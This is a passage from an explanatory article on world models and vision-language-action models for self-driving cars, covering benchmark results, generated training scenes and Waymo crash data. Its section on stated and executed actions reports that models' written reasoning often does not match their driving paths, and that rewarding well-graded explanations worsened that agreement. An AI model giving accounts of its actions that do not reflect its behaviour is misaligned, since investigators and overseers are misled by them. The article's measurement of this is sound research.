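Other models divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict which of them will be filled. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) gives Drive-OccWorld as an example. A sofa fills its cubes whether or not the system has a name for it, which makes this the safest format for unfamiliar solid objects. However, the cubes do not show whether an object is soft or heavy, and the model still has to predict how the object will move. An area 80 metres square and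 6 metres high contains 600,000 cubes that are 40 centimetres wide, so each prediction takes much more computation than one for a short list of objects.

A third group of models predicts compressed features, the abstract kind of description that LeCun favours. This is fast because a list of features is smaller than an image. But the features retain the kinds of detail that were useful in training, so for a new object they may preserve its size and position but lose a loose strap that makes it dangerous.

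Video models can show anything a camera can see, and many were first trained on general video, which includes falling furniture. But they are also by far the slowest. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that uses eight A100 graphics processors to produce six camera views and a laser scan at seven frames per second at its lowest resolution. At that speed, comparing 100 three-second plans at ten frames per second would require 3,000 frames and take about seven minutes. Another component would then have to find the danger in the generated images.

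### World-action models

World-action models are networks that learn to predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. Many of them generate a video of the next few seconds and use it to choose a path. Two systems from 2026 use video only during training.

*SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a general video generator of 5 billion parameters with a network of about 1 billion parameters that outputs a path. During training, the generator learns to predict future images from one front-camera image, and the smaller network learns to predict the human driver's path. Both use the same internal representation of the current image, so the video task also shapes the information available to the path network. When driving, the system outputs a path without generating future video.

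The main test was NAVSIM, a collection of real driving scenes that leaves out trivial ones, such as a car standing still. It scores a proposed four-second path from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a margin from other vehicles, making progress and driving comfortably. Human drivers score 94.8. The other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does, although some papers call NAVSIM a closed-loop test.

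Zhao and colleagues measured how each training choice affected SimWAM's score. The model scored 86.5 with the video generator left unchanged, 88.4 when the generator was adjusted to help choose paths, and 90.3 when the generator also had to predict future video. Predicting video in training therefore added 1.9 points, closing almost a third of the remaining gap to human drivers. Reinforcement learning, with the driving score as the reward, then raised the result to 91.9.

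Other tested versions gave the path network access to the predicted video. They scored 90.1 and 90.2, slightly less than the version without access, and took about 1.5 seconds per plan instead of 0.52. A car at 25 m/s travels about 25 metres in that extra second. DriveWAM, a separate system that starts from the same video generator and predicts while driving, scored 90.1.

Metis, from the carmaker Li Auto and several universities, has a similar design with one difference. During training, its video generator can see the planned path, so it learns what the scene will look like if the car takes that path. The path network cannot see the video. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Metis*, compared this arrangement with two others, using a newer version of the NAVSIM score:

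| What the two parts can see in training | Standard scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Video and path see each other | 87.4 | 28.0 |
| Neither sees the other | 88.3 | 29.4 |
| Video sees path, but not the reverse | 88.8 | 31.6 |

The hard scenes come from a separate test called navhard, with 244 safety-critical recordings. A planner first proposes a path from the real images, then plans again from artificial images of the view from nearby positions it might have reached. This tests recovery from small errors, so it is closer to closed-loop driving than the standard test. On these scenes, hiding the video from the path network raised the score by 1.4 points, and letting the video generator see the path added another 2.2. But all three versions learned to predict video, so the comparison does not show how much that task helped.

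On a consumer graphics card, Metis took 1.38 seconds to run with its video and 0.17 seconds without it. The score was 0.3 points higher with the video, but that version also refined each answer in ten steps, while the faster one used two. In a separate test, increasing the steps from two to ten produced the same 0.3-point gain, so the video probably added nothing to the score.

These results suggest that a network can get much of the benefit of prediction during training. They provide less evidence about the planning loop, because each version generated only one future, which it either used or ignored, and none compared the consequences of several actions.

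WoTE, a 2025 system that uses a world model to evaluate candidate paths, scored 88.3 on NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive, which has the same sensors but no world model, scored 88.1. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak, but it shows no sign of a large advantage from using a world model.

Zeng and Dong's survey also lists FutureX, which switches between quick reactions and slower reasoning with a world model. This could reduce the average computing time, but the switch has to detect when a scene needs the slower reasoning, and novelty detectors are still poor at that.

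### GraphWorld and closed-loop driving

GraphWorld, which Song, Jia and colleagues (2026) added to existing end-to-end networks, predicts compressed features instead of images while driving. It combines information about nearby road users with their recent movements and the map to form an internal state of the traffic around the car. It then moves this state slightly towards a predicted later state and uses the result to adjust the proposed paths. It does not try out different actions. Even with these steps, it produces 51 plans per second.

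Bench2Drive is a proper closed-loop test, with 220 simulated routes covering 44 kinds of difficult traffic situation, such as merging and emergency braking. Song and colleagues added GraphWorld to three existing networks. The share of routes completed rose from 16.7% to 25.5% for SparseDrive, and from 15.9% to 22.6% and from 33.2% to 44.2% for the other two. Three improvements of this size are unlikely to be chance, though even the best version failed on more than half of the routes.

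The value of prediction seems to depend heavily on the test. Much of the improvement in SparseDrive's success rate may come simply from collecting information about neighbouring vehicles. Adding only the part that does this raised the rate to 23.9%. Adding the part that predicts how the state will change, and adjusts the paths accordingly, raised it by only another 1.6 percentage points, or three to four routes. On NAVSIM, prediction gave most of the gain. The first part raised the score from 85.1 to 85.5, and the second raised it to 90.1.

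GraphWorld also shows how a world model can leave out the hazard that matters. It includes only road users within a set distance, and 10 metres worked best in the paper's tests. With that limit, it would leave out the falling sofa 30 metres ahead. The rest of the network might still detect the sofa, but GraphWorld would make no prediction about it.

On navhard, GraphWorld scored 53.6. The next best learned planner in Song and colleagues' comparison, DiffVLA, scored 45.0 without a world model. Two other planners with world models scored only 34.9 and 30.9, and Metis scored 32.2 in its own paper, so a world model alone does not ensure a good score. The published ablations cover other tests, so it is unclear how much of GraphWorld's lead comes from prediction. Scores for the same planner also vary between papers. DiffusionDrive scored 27.5 in Li and colleagues' table and 24.2 in Song and colleagues'.

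PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023, runs a planning loop. It simulates a small set of paths using hand-written assumptions about traffic and picks the one with the best score. It reached 51.3 on navhard, far above most of the learned planners. But it received the true positions of all objects instead of camera images, so its score mainly suggests that simple prediction is enough to plan fairly well when those positions are known.

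| Test | Consequences of the car's actions | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, standard | A fixed four-second path; nobody reacts | Ordinary driving without the easiest cases |
| navhard | A second plan from nearby positions | Safety-critical |
| Waymo's long-tail test | None | Rare |
| Bench2Drive | Full simulation | Difficult, but of kinds found in the training data |

None of these tests combines rare scenes with full closed-loop driving. Zhao and colleagues also ran SimWAM on the Waymo test, which compares a proposed path with paths that people have rated. SimWAM scored 7.84, and the next best system in their comparison scored 7.78. They did not repeat the test without video prediction, so the result does not show whether a world model helps in rare scenes. On a separate set of rated scenes, SimWAM scored 8.29 and the human drivers scored 8.13, but SimWAM had already been trained on those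 scenes during reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues came closest to testing unusual behaviour when they evaluated proposed paths against artificially aggressive traffic. On average, 0.74% of GraphWorld's paths led to a collision, compared with 1.03% for SparseDrive and 0.75% for DIVER, which has no world model. The test was open-loop, and all the hazards were vehicles.

### Prediction errors in rare scenes

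The main objection to explicit world models is that they learn from the same long-tailed data as other networks. If the driving recordings contain no falling furniture, nothing in a world model's training ensures that it will predict a falling sofa correctly. Its predictions would be less accurate in the rare scenes that are supposed to justify building it than in ordinary traffic, where a planner could manage without it.

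Errors also grow as the model looks further ahead, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that every step adds an error of at most η and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps, the error is at most

η(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If η is 10 centimetres and L is 1.1, the limit is 1.6 metres after ten steps and 16 metres after 30. A lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so the later predictions would be nearly useless for choosing a path.

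GraphWorld avoids long chains of predictions, but it too did worse with more distant targets. In an open-loop test on real recordings, 2.33% of SparseDrive's paths led to a collision at six seconds. The rate fell to 1.95% when GraphWorld learned to match its state to the next moment, but only to 2.26% when it learned to match a state three moments ahead.

Supporters reply that predicting a scene gives a network far more to learn from than copying the driver. A four-second path in NAVSIM consists of eight points with three numbers each, or 24 numbers. At SimWAM's resolution, eight video frames for the same period contain about 6 million colour values. Most of these show road, sky and buildings, and neighbouring values are often nearly the same, so the useful information grows much less than the raw count. Still, the video shows how a wobbling sofa moved even when the driver ignored it and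 the recorded path contains no trace of it.

Predicting the scene may also give a more consistent training signal than imitating drivers' ambiguous choices, because an obstacle's behavior does not depend on which side the driver passes it. But a rare event, such as a falling sofa, still has to appear in the video, and extra detail from ordinary scenes does not supply examples of it.

General video could fill part of that gap, since it contains falling, rolling and sliding objects that driving recordings lack. The results for Metis fit this idea. With a smaller video generator, it did about as well on standard scenes but scored 28.8 on navhard, compared with 31.2 with a larger generator and a path network of similar size. Before reinforcement learning, SimWAM scored 88.7 with a lightweight generator and 90.3 with its usual one. However, larger generators may simply be better at perception,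 and neither study tested whether the generators predicted unusual objects correctly.

SimWAM's 1.9-point gain is the clearest evidence that video prediction adds useful supervision. Zhao and colleagues also trained small probes on its representation of the current image. The probes predicted other vehicles' movements more accurately if the network had learned to predict video, so the explicit task had improved the network's implicit knowledge.

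The evidence therefore gives some support to the fifth premise, that an explicit world model would supply the abilities missing from learned drivers, but mainly for training. A car might get much of the benefit without a separate model on board. Nobody has yet shown that a car using a learned world model while driving handles rare objects better than one using a comparable network without a world model. A test of this would have to include hazards missing from the training data and let the car's actions affect what happens next.

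### Practising in generated scenes

A world model that is too slow to use while driving can still be useful in a data centre, where a few minutes of computing are acceptable. Engineers can train a driving network inside the model. Raw2Drive, which uses world models for reinforcement learning, completed 50.2% of the Bench2Drive routes, more than any other system in Song and colleagues' comparison. Engineers can also use a model to create specific scenes that the fleet has rarely or never recorded.

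Waymo (2026) described a generator for this purpose, the Waymo World Model. The company announced it on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and the distance measurements of its laser sensors.

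Engineers can control the scenes in three ways. They can specify the car's own movements, for example to test whether it could safely have kept driving instead of giving way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe what they want in words, from a change of weather to an entirely artificial scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street, and a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top.

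Older simulators reconstruct a recorded street and move the car through it. Waymo notes that the images break down when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded those views. A generative model can fill in the missing parts. Waymo's model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the images and laser measurements that a Waymo car would have received, so other people's recordings can be used as a source of rare events.

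Genie's general training partly addresses the objection about long-tailed data, since knowledge of elephants or floods can come from outside the fleet, but it does not make the generated behaviour correct. A sofa that looks realistic may still slide too far or stop too soon, and in the example above that difference determined whether gentle braking avoided a crash. Zeng and Dong warn that better-looking predictions do not necessarily make driving safer. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that simulated data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

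Waymo says that the model prepares its cars for rare situations before they encounter them, but it published no measurement of the effect on driving. Its account shows that engineers can now generate such scenes on request. Waymo does not report how often the cars handled these scenes well, or whether practice on them improved the cars' responses to real ones.

### The tree-hauling truck

Cheng and colleagues used M⁴World to measure one such effect in the case of a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hid almost the entire vehicle from behind. Fewer than five clips of such trucks had turned up in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

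The researchers first adapted their generator to this one case. They mixed the few real clips with an equal share of ordinary driving and trained only a small set of additional weights for a few hundred steps. Keeping the original weights fixed helped preserve what the generator had learned about positions, weather and light. It could then place the truck in many scenes, guided by a description, a picture and a box marking where the truck should be.

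Researchers generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. They trained an object detector with and without the generated clips and tested both versions on 99 labelled views of tree-hauling trucks. Adding the clips raised recall, the share of these views in which the detector found the truck, from 1.0% (1 view) to 69.7% (69 views). Average precision on ordinary objects hardly changed, going from 66.7% to 66.8%.

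Adding 1% more data produced a large improvement, which supports Mobileye's view that engineers can fix a known failure by increasing its share of the training data. The result also shows that a planner can fail before prediction begins. A world model that predicts tracked objects would have had no truck in its input in 98 of the 99 cases.

Cheng and colleagues do not compare their detector with one trained on the few real clips repeated 500 times, so some of the gain may come from showing the truck more often rather than from the variety that the generator added. The 99 views probably include only a few different trucks, because the company had rarely recorded any, and some of those trucks may have helped to adapt the generator. Better detection should help with braking, but the detector did not drive a car, and Cheng and colleagues leave tests of driving in generated scenes to future work.

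Their second method requires no recording of the rare object. An engineer edits the first frame of an ordinary video, for example by replacing a bus with a tree-hauling truck, and the generator applies the change to the other camera views and later frames. The researchers showed examples but did not measure whether training on them helps.

### Choosing what to generate

Someone has to think of a scene before a generator can produce it. Waymo's engineers write the descriptions, and Cheng and colleagues chose the tree-hauling truck because they already knew about it. A generator can then supply hundreds of variations on that idea, with different weather, roads and traffic, but the idea still has to come from a person. Mobileye's Meteor starts from recorded failures, so it also depends on a first example.

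Xu and colleagues propose scoring scenes to decide which ones deserve attention:

V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)

R measures the physical danger in scene s, U is the current network's uncertainty about the scene, and D is the scene's distance from the existing training data. The three weights w set how much each term counts. The scores have to change as the network learns, because it learns less from a scene that it now handles confidently.

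The formula can rank a long list of generated scenes so that people would not have to inspect them all, but it cannot add a scene that is missing from the list. Its uncertainty term has the same weakness as other novelty measures, because a detector that misses the tree-hauling truck may report an empty road with high confidence. Choosing the weights also requires judging whether to prepare for a common, moderate danger or a very rare catastrophe.

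An automatic search can cover more situations than a person can. The adversary in the 2023 fear-based learner, for instance, finds dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles without anyone describing them, but only among the movements its simulator allows. A language model could suggest stranger scenes, and engineers would then have to decide which were plausible enough to be worth the computing time.

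Familiar dangers can also cause trouble. The Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, three months after the company had presented its generated flood. It issued a second recall in June after some cars drove into closed motorway construction zones. The column points out that a car may enter such a zone because it missed the signs, or because it saw them but prioritised another risk. More pictures of roadworks might help with the first failure, but the second requires scenes that combine the two risks, and engineers may not know to create them until a car has made the mistake.

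## Reasoning in language about unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can generate practice scenes only for hazards that someone has thought of. A vision-language-action model might prepare a car for some hazards that no one has. This type of network takes in camera images and text and outputs a path, often after writing a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. Its general training on text and pictures may cover things that driving recordings lack, such as what a mattress is or what a police officer's wave means. If that knowledge is enough, a car could handle rare scenes without an explicit world model.

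### From images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of these models, built by Nvidia. The model receives camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and, in some versions, the route. Its vision-language model turns these inputs into tokens and generates a short explanation, one token at a time. If the car is following the pickup truck, the explanation might be that the car should leave a larger gap because the sofa is loose.

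A smaller network then produces the path. It starts with random values for acceleration and steering and adjusts them in steps:

a[k+1] = a[k] + δ × v(a[k], o, r)

Here a[k] is the plan after k steps, o is the images and recent motion, and r is the written explanation. The network v estimates how the plan should change, and δ is the size of each step. Ten steps turn the random values into a path of about six seconds. The explanation can influence the path because v takes r as an input, but v can also learn to rely on the images and ignore r.

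This procedure does not compare the consequences of braking and swerving, as a planner with an explicit world model would. Anything the network has learned about how objects move stays implicit. However, the procedure can use knowledge that has little to do with motion and that a forecast of where everyone will walk does not contain. For example, many texts explain that a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light, or that drivers should not use a gap in a parade to cross the street.

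In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher described giving a rare road scene to Gemini, Google's general model. Gemini identified the whole situation correctly, including a distant petrol station. One chosen example shows that Gemini can do this, but not how often it succeeds. Recognising a scene is also easier than driving through it. Waymo wrote in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models reason well about what is going on but lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own.

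### KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether models that reason in words cope better with unusual scenes. They recorded driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest over two years and selected 1,000 nine-second clips for a dataset called KITScenes LongTail. They chose routes with many roadworks and junctions and looked for bad weather, road closures and accidents. They also included driving that is uncommon in nuScenes, an older dataset, so their long tail covers driving at night and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, which are both familiar to experienced drivers. A protest by climate activists is a stranger example. The dataset therefore mostly tests difficult driving, and fewer of its scenes would puzzle a person.

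Each clip comes with an instruction, such as "turn right", and three reference paths for the next five seconds. The multi-maneuver score depends on which reference a model's path most resembles:

| Closest reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| What an expert driver did | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
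| Crashing | 0 |

For the first three, a path loses one point if it is much jerkier than the reference and another if it winds more. The score also shrinks with distance from the reference:

score = similarity × reference score

The similarity between a path and a reference is 1 within a tolerance that grows with speed, and falls to 0 at twice that tolerance. A path with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed reference scores 5.25. A path that matches no reference scores 3.5, less any comfort penalty, and one that is inconsistent with the car's current motion scores 0.

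The test is open-loop, so the researchers compared its scores with results from a closed-loop simulator and found a correlation of 0.59. The score accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop performance, compared with a fifth for the usual measure, distance from the expert's path.

The models were public versions, run without further training. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the path included every action in the model's written reasoning.

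| Model | Type | Score | All stated actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end driving | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | End-to-end driving | 3.52 | – |
| Epona | Driving world model | 2.74 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Driving with reasoning | 3.91 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving with reasoning | 4.69 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |
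| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 4.40 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | 30% |

Three of the four driving models with reasoning did better than the three without it, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below UniAD and DMAD. Even the best model averaged about half the maximum. Wagner and colleagues interpret averages near 4 as typically safe paths that ignore the instruction. But both Alpamayo models had a median of 3.5, the score for a path that matches none of the references, so it is hard to tell how safe their typical path was.

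The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Nvidia had 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries to train Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of the two Alpamayo models in the table. UniAD was trained on nuScenes, which contains only a few hours of driving in Boston and Singapore.

The general-purpose models' results are better evidence that broad knowledge carries over to driving. These models received only the current front image, the car's recent path and the instruction, while the driving models received images from all the cameras. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash still did clearly better than UniAD and DMAD. These results date from August 2026, and stronger general models have appeared since.

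Epona's low score is weak evidence against explicit world models. Epona is only one system, it was running on an unfamiliar car and cameras, and it proposed one path instead of comparing the predicted results of several actions. Its median score was 2.5, the score for a path that matches no reference and loses one point for comfort. Some of the low score may come from rough paths rather than bad predictions. The result does show that a network can learn to generate driving video and still plan badly in unusual scenes.

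### Stated and executed actions

To measure whether a model follows its own reasoning, Wagner and colleagues looked for four actions in each explanation: the acceleration and the steering for the first three seconds, and both again for the last two. There are five options for each, from "decelerate strongly" to "accelerate strongly" and from "steer to the left" to "steer to the right". A small language model converts the relevant text into a list of numbers, z, and the label is the option whose own numbers μ point in the most similar direction:

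label = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

Simple rules also assign labels to the path. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, a path counts as straight if it ends less than half a metre to the side of the car's initial heading. The researchers then compare the two sets of labels.

Across all ten reasoning models, the share of scenes in which all four labels agreed ranged from 3% to 50%. This standard is strict. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its individual stated actions, and at that rate all four would match only 10% of the time if the matches were independent. Accepting the second-closest label for the text as well raised its match rate to 67%, so about a quarter of its mismatches may have been borderline. The driving models also wrote in their usual style and were not asked to state these four actions, which may have made their text harder to classify. Even so, a third or more of Alpamayo 2's stated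 actions did not match its path.

The researchers next compared the stated actions with the path by feeding the actions into a simple model of how a car moves and scoring the path that resulted. Scores rose for eight of the ten models and fell for the two Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.90, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose only from 4.05 to 4.10. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models reason better than they steer. However, part of the improvement may come from tuning, because they had tuned the simple car model on 500 clips from the same dataset and the networks had no such preparation.

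A further test suggests that the written reasoning has little effect on the path. When the researchers hid the explanation from the part of the network that produces the path, or stopped the model from reasoning at all, scores rose slightly for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA and fell slightly for OneVL. When they made the two Alpamayo models write gibberish, the paths remained mostly sensible. In OneVL, a separate component writes the explanation, and the path does not depend on that text. An investigator who read such an explanation after a crash could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the cause.

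Nvidia encountered a related problem in training. In *Alpamayo-R1*, rewarding explanations that another AI model judged to be good raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a second reward for agreement raised it to 85%. The later Alpamayo models scored much lower on the German clips, but Nvidia tested on its own scenes and used a coarser check, similar to the one it had used for the reward in training.

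### Waymo's long-tail scenes and Poutine

Waymo's long-tail dataset contains rarer events. To build it, Xu, Lin and colleagues (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) searched the company's driving logs with hand-written rules and Gemini. In one set of 6.4 million miles, the search kept 0.1%, and human reviewers then discarded about 70% of that. The dataset has 4,021 clips in 11 categories, one of which covers animals, furniture and other objects on the road.

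In each test scene, human raters look at several possible five-second paths and grade three of them. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path receives the grade of the rated path it matches, or less if it lies outside a tolerance:

score = grade × 0.1^(e − 1)

Here e is the larger of the sideways and lengthways errors, each divided by its tolerance. The formula applies when e is above 1. A path scores 6.3 if it is 20% outside the tolerance around a path graded 10. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

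The tolerance is generous. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, it allows an error of 7.2 metres lengthways at five seconds, which could be the difference between stopping just short of a sofa and hitting it. The test is also open-loop. The 2,037 training clips come from the same 11 categories as the test clips, so a good score shows competence with rare kinds of scene but not necessarily with new ones.

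*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters. Before any driving training, the model scored 5.59, so general knowledge alone was far from enough. The researchers trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. A much larger model, which could see the path the driver went on to take, wrote explanations of the driver's actions in these recordings. The small model learned to name the important objects, explain the situation, choose a general manoeuvre and write out five points along a path. The researchers then finished the training with reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes with human grades.

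The researchers tested which parts of this recipe mattered, before the reinforcement learning stage:

| Version | Score on validation scenes |
|---|---|
| Trained without explanations | 7.94 |
| Trained with explanations, writes none while driving | 8.12 |
| Trained with explanations, writes them while driving | 8.08 |
| The recorded driving itself | 8.13 |

Explanations helped during training but not while driving. SimWAM similarly benefited from learning to predict video, though it generated none while driving. Explanations may give the network more to learn from than the path does, because they identify which object made the driver slow down.

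Since then, the best scores on Waymo's hidden test scenes have come from systems with and without language:

- Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 with Alpamayo 1.5 and a controller that adjusts the influence of its explanations.
- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, reached 8.110 with no language model and no world model.
- *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079 for a vision-language-action model that learned to make its stated manoeuvres agree with its path.

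Poutine had scored 7.99 on the same scenes, and SimWAM 7.84. The gap between the top two is tiny on a scale from 4 to 10, and both are close to the 8.13 that the recorded driving scored on the validation scenes. The test may soon be unable to distinguish between good systems. Its hardest category, a set of hand-selected scenes, leaves more room for improvement, as a smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.251 there and 8.060 overall.

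GGDriver most directly challenges the idea that rare scenes require reasoning in words, because it plans without any text and matches the best language-based planners on this test. It proposes 64 paths and, before ranking them, re-examines in full detail the parts of the images that each path would cross. A coarse summary of the scene can easily lose a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, who covers only a small patch of the image. Sun and colleagues call the system pure imitation learning, though its ranking component also learned from scores based on the human grades. Its vision network had general training on images, so the result doesn't establish how much a car gains from broad visual knowledge.

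### Alpamayo in open-loop and closed-loop tests

Nvidia required each explanation used to train Alpamayo-R1 to link a specific driving decision to causes already visible at that moment. This was meant to prevent a common flaw, in which a writer who can see the whole clip cites an event that the driver could not yet have known about. Nvidia prepared 700,000 clips this way, using both human and automatic labelling.

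The 12% gain that *Alpamayo-R1* reports on hard cases is an open-loop result. The model proposed six paths for each scene, and its score was the average distance over six seconds between the closest of them and the recorded path. That distance was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 for a version trained on the same clips without explanations. In ordinary scenes, the gain was about 5%. These are small differences in position, and a path can be closer to the human driver's without being safer.

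Closed-loop tests on 75 difficult simulated scenes gave less certain results. The car left the road in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without (roughly eight scenes and 13). It came too close to another road user in 3% of scenes with reasoning and 4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The researchers also excluded any event in which the car was more than four metres from the recorded path, so the test could not fully measure the effects of a large swerve.

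Seo and Joa examined the influence of the explanation more directly. At each step towards a path, they calculated the next adjustment with and without the explanation, and combined the two:

v = v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

With w = 0 the explanation has no effect, and w = 1 gives the original model. They tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 300 simulated closed-loop scenes of ten seconds each:

| Weight on the explanation | Scenes passed | Collisions at fault |
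|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The car passed a scene if it caused no collision and stayed on the road. In the last row, small networks set the weight after learning from trials which settings led to better paths.

In open-loop scenes from the same simulator, removing the explanation had reduced the model's error by 3%, which agrees with the results on the German clips. In closed-loop driving, there were eight more collisions in 300 scenes without the explanation. It may help most when the car's actions affect what it encounters next. But each version drove each scene only once, and a difference this small could be chance. The small networks also needed separate training, so their success is not evidence that the model itself could detect when its reasoning was reliable.

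### Delay and onboard computing

Short explanations need not take long. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path with an explanation on a powerful workstation processor, compared with 29 milliseconds without one. A car moving at 25 m/s travels less than two metres in the additional 70 milliseconds. However, the explanation was only about 40 tokens long. Generating one ten times as long at the same rate would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel more than 17 metres.

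Other designs are much slower. *Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that two existing models took 3.1 and 31 seconds per scene on an older workstation processor. A car at motorway speed would travel nearly 80 metres before the faster model finished.

A car also has limited space and power for computers. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its largest driving models are too big to run on its vehicles, so it trains smaller models to reproduce their behaviour. A small model may copy the large one less well in rare scenes than in common ones, since its training data also contains few rare scenes. Waymo does not report how much of the large models' knowledge of rare scenes the smaller models retain.

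### Reasoning only when a scene calls for it

One response to the delay is to use slow reasoning only for scenes that need it. Alpamayo-R1 writes an explanation for every input, but its paper proposes limiting this to ambiguous or dangerous scenes. The paper cites AdaThinkDrive, a system that learned through reinforcement learning when to reason and when to act immediately. The idea resembles LeCun's division between quick reactions and deliberate planning, but uses written reasoning in place of a world model.

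Waymo describes a related design for its cars. A fast component combines data from cameras, lasers and radar, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. The fast component may detect enough room to pass, while the slow one can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A separate safety layer checks the resulting path. Waymo calls the whole system a world model, so in practice one system can use both language and prediction. The company does not say whether the slow component runs continuously or only when needed, or how often it prevents a mistake.

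A novelty detector could trigger the slow reasoning, and a false alarm would do less harm than one that made the car brake. If 1% of ordinary scenes triggered extra reasoning, the car would waste a little computing time and passengers would notice nothing. A missed alarm is more serious, because the car would treat a strange scene as ordinary. The car also needs a computer powerful enough to run the slow model, even if that model rarely runs.

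Slow reasoning suits situations that last for several seconds, such as a road closure or an officer directing traffic. Once the sofa has left the truck, the car may have only two seconds to act, so the fast part of the system has to brake. Slow reasoning would have been more useful earlier, while one strap still held the sofa, but the system would first have had to flag the truck as unusual.

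## What driverless taxis show on the road

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators or on recordings, where mistakes hurt nobody, but driverless taxis must handle whatever happens on public roads. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Their record is the best available evidence of how often self-driving cars come to harm in practice. It doesn't show the effect of any one ability, because the cars combine learned networks with laser sensors, maps, written rules and help from staff.

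### Crash rates

On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
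| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 3 and 58 serious crashes, even though 3 is a small number.

The human rate is harder to establish. Waymo started with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and left out freeways. It assumed that police never hear about 32% of crashes with any injury, and raised the human rate for those crashes to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not correct for this in serious crashes or airbag deployments, although some of those probably go unreported too.

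Waymo also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.6. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.4, the average human drivers would have with the same mix. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the official mileage data are annual averages. The results also come from cities that don't get much snow.

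The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so Waymo's figures estimate what happens when its cars replace average human drivers. The cars would compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers.

The types of crash bear on the first premise of the argument, that rare situations account for most of the remaining danger. These are the largest groups of injury crashes:

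| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
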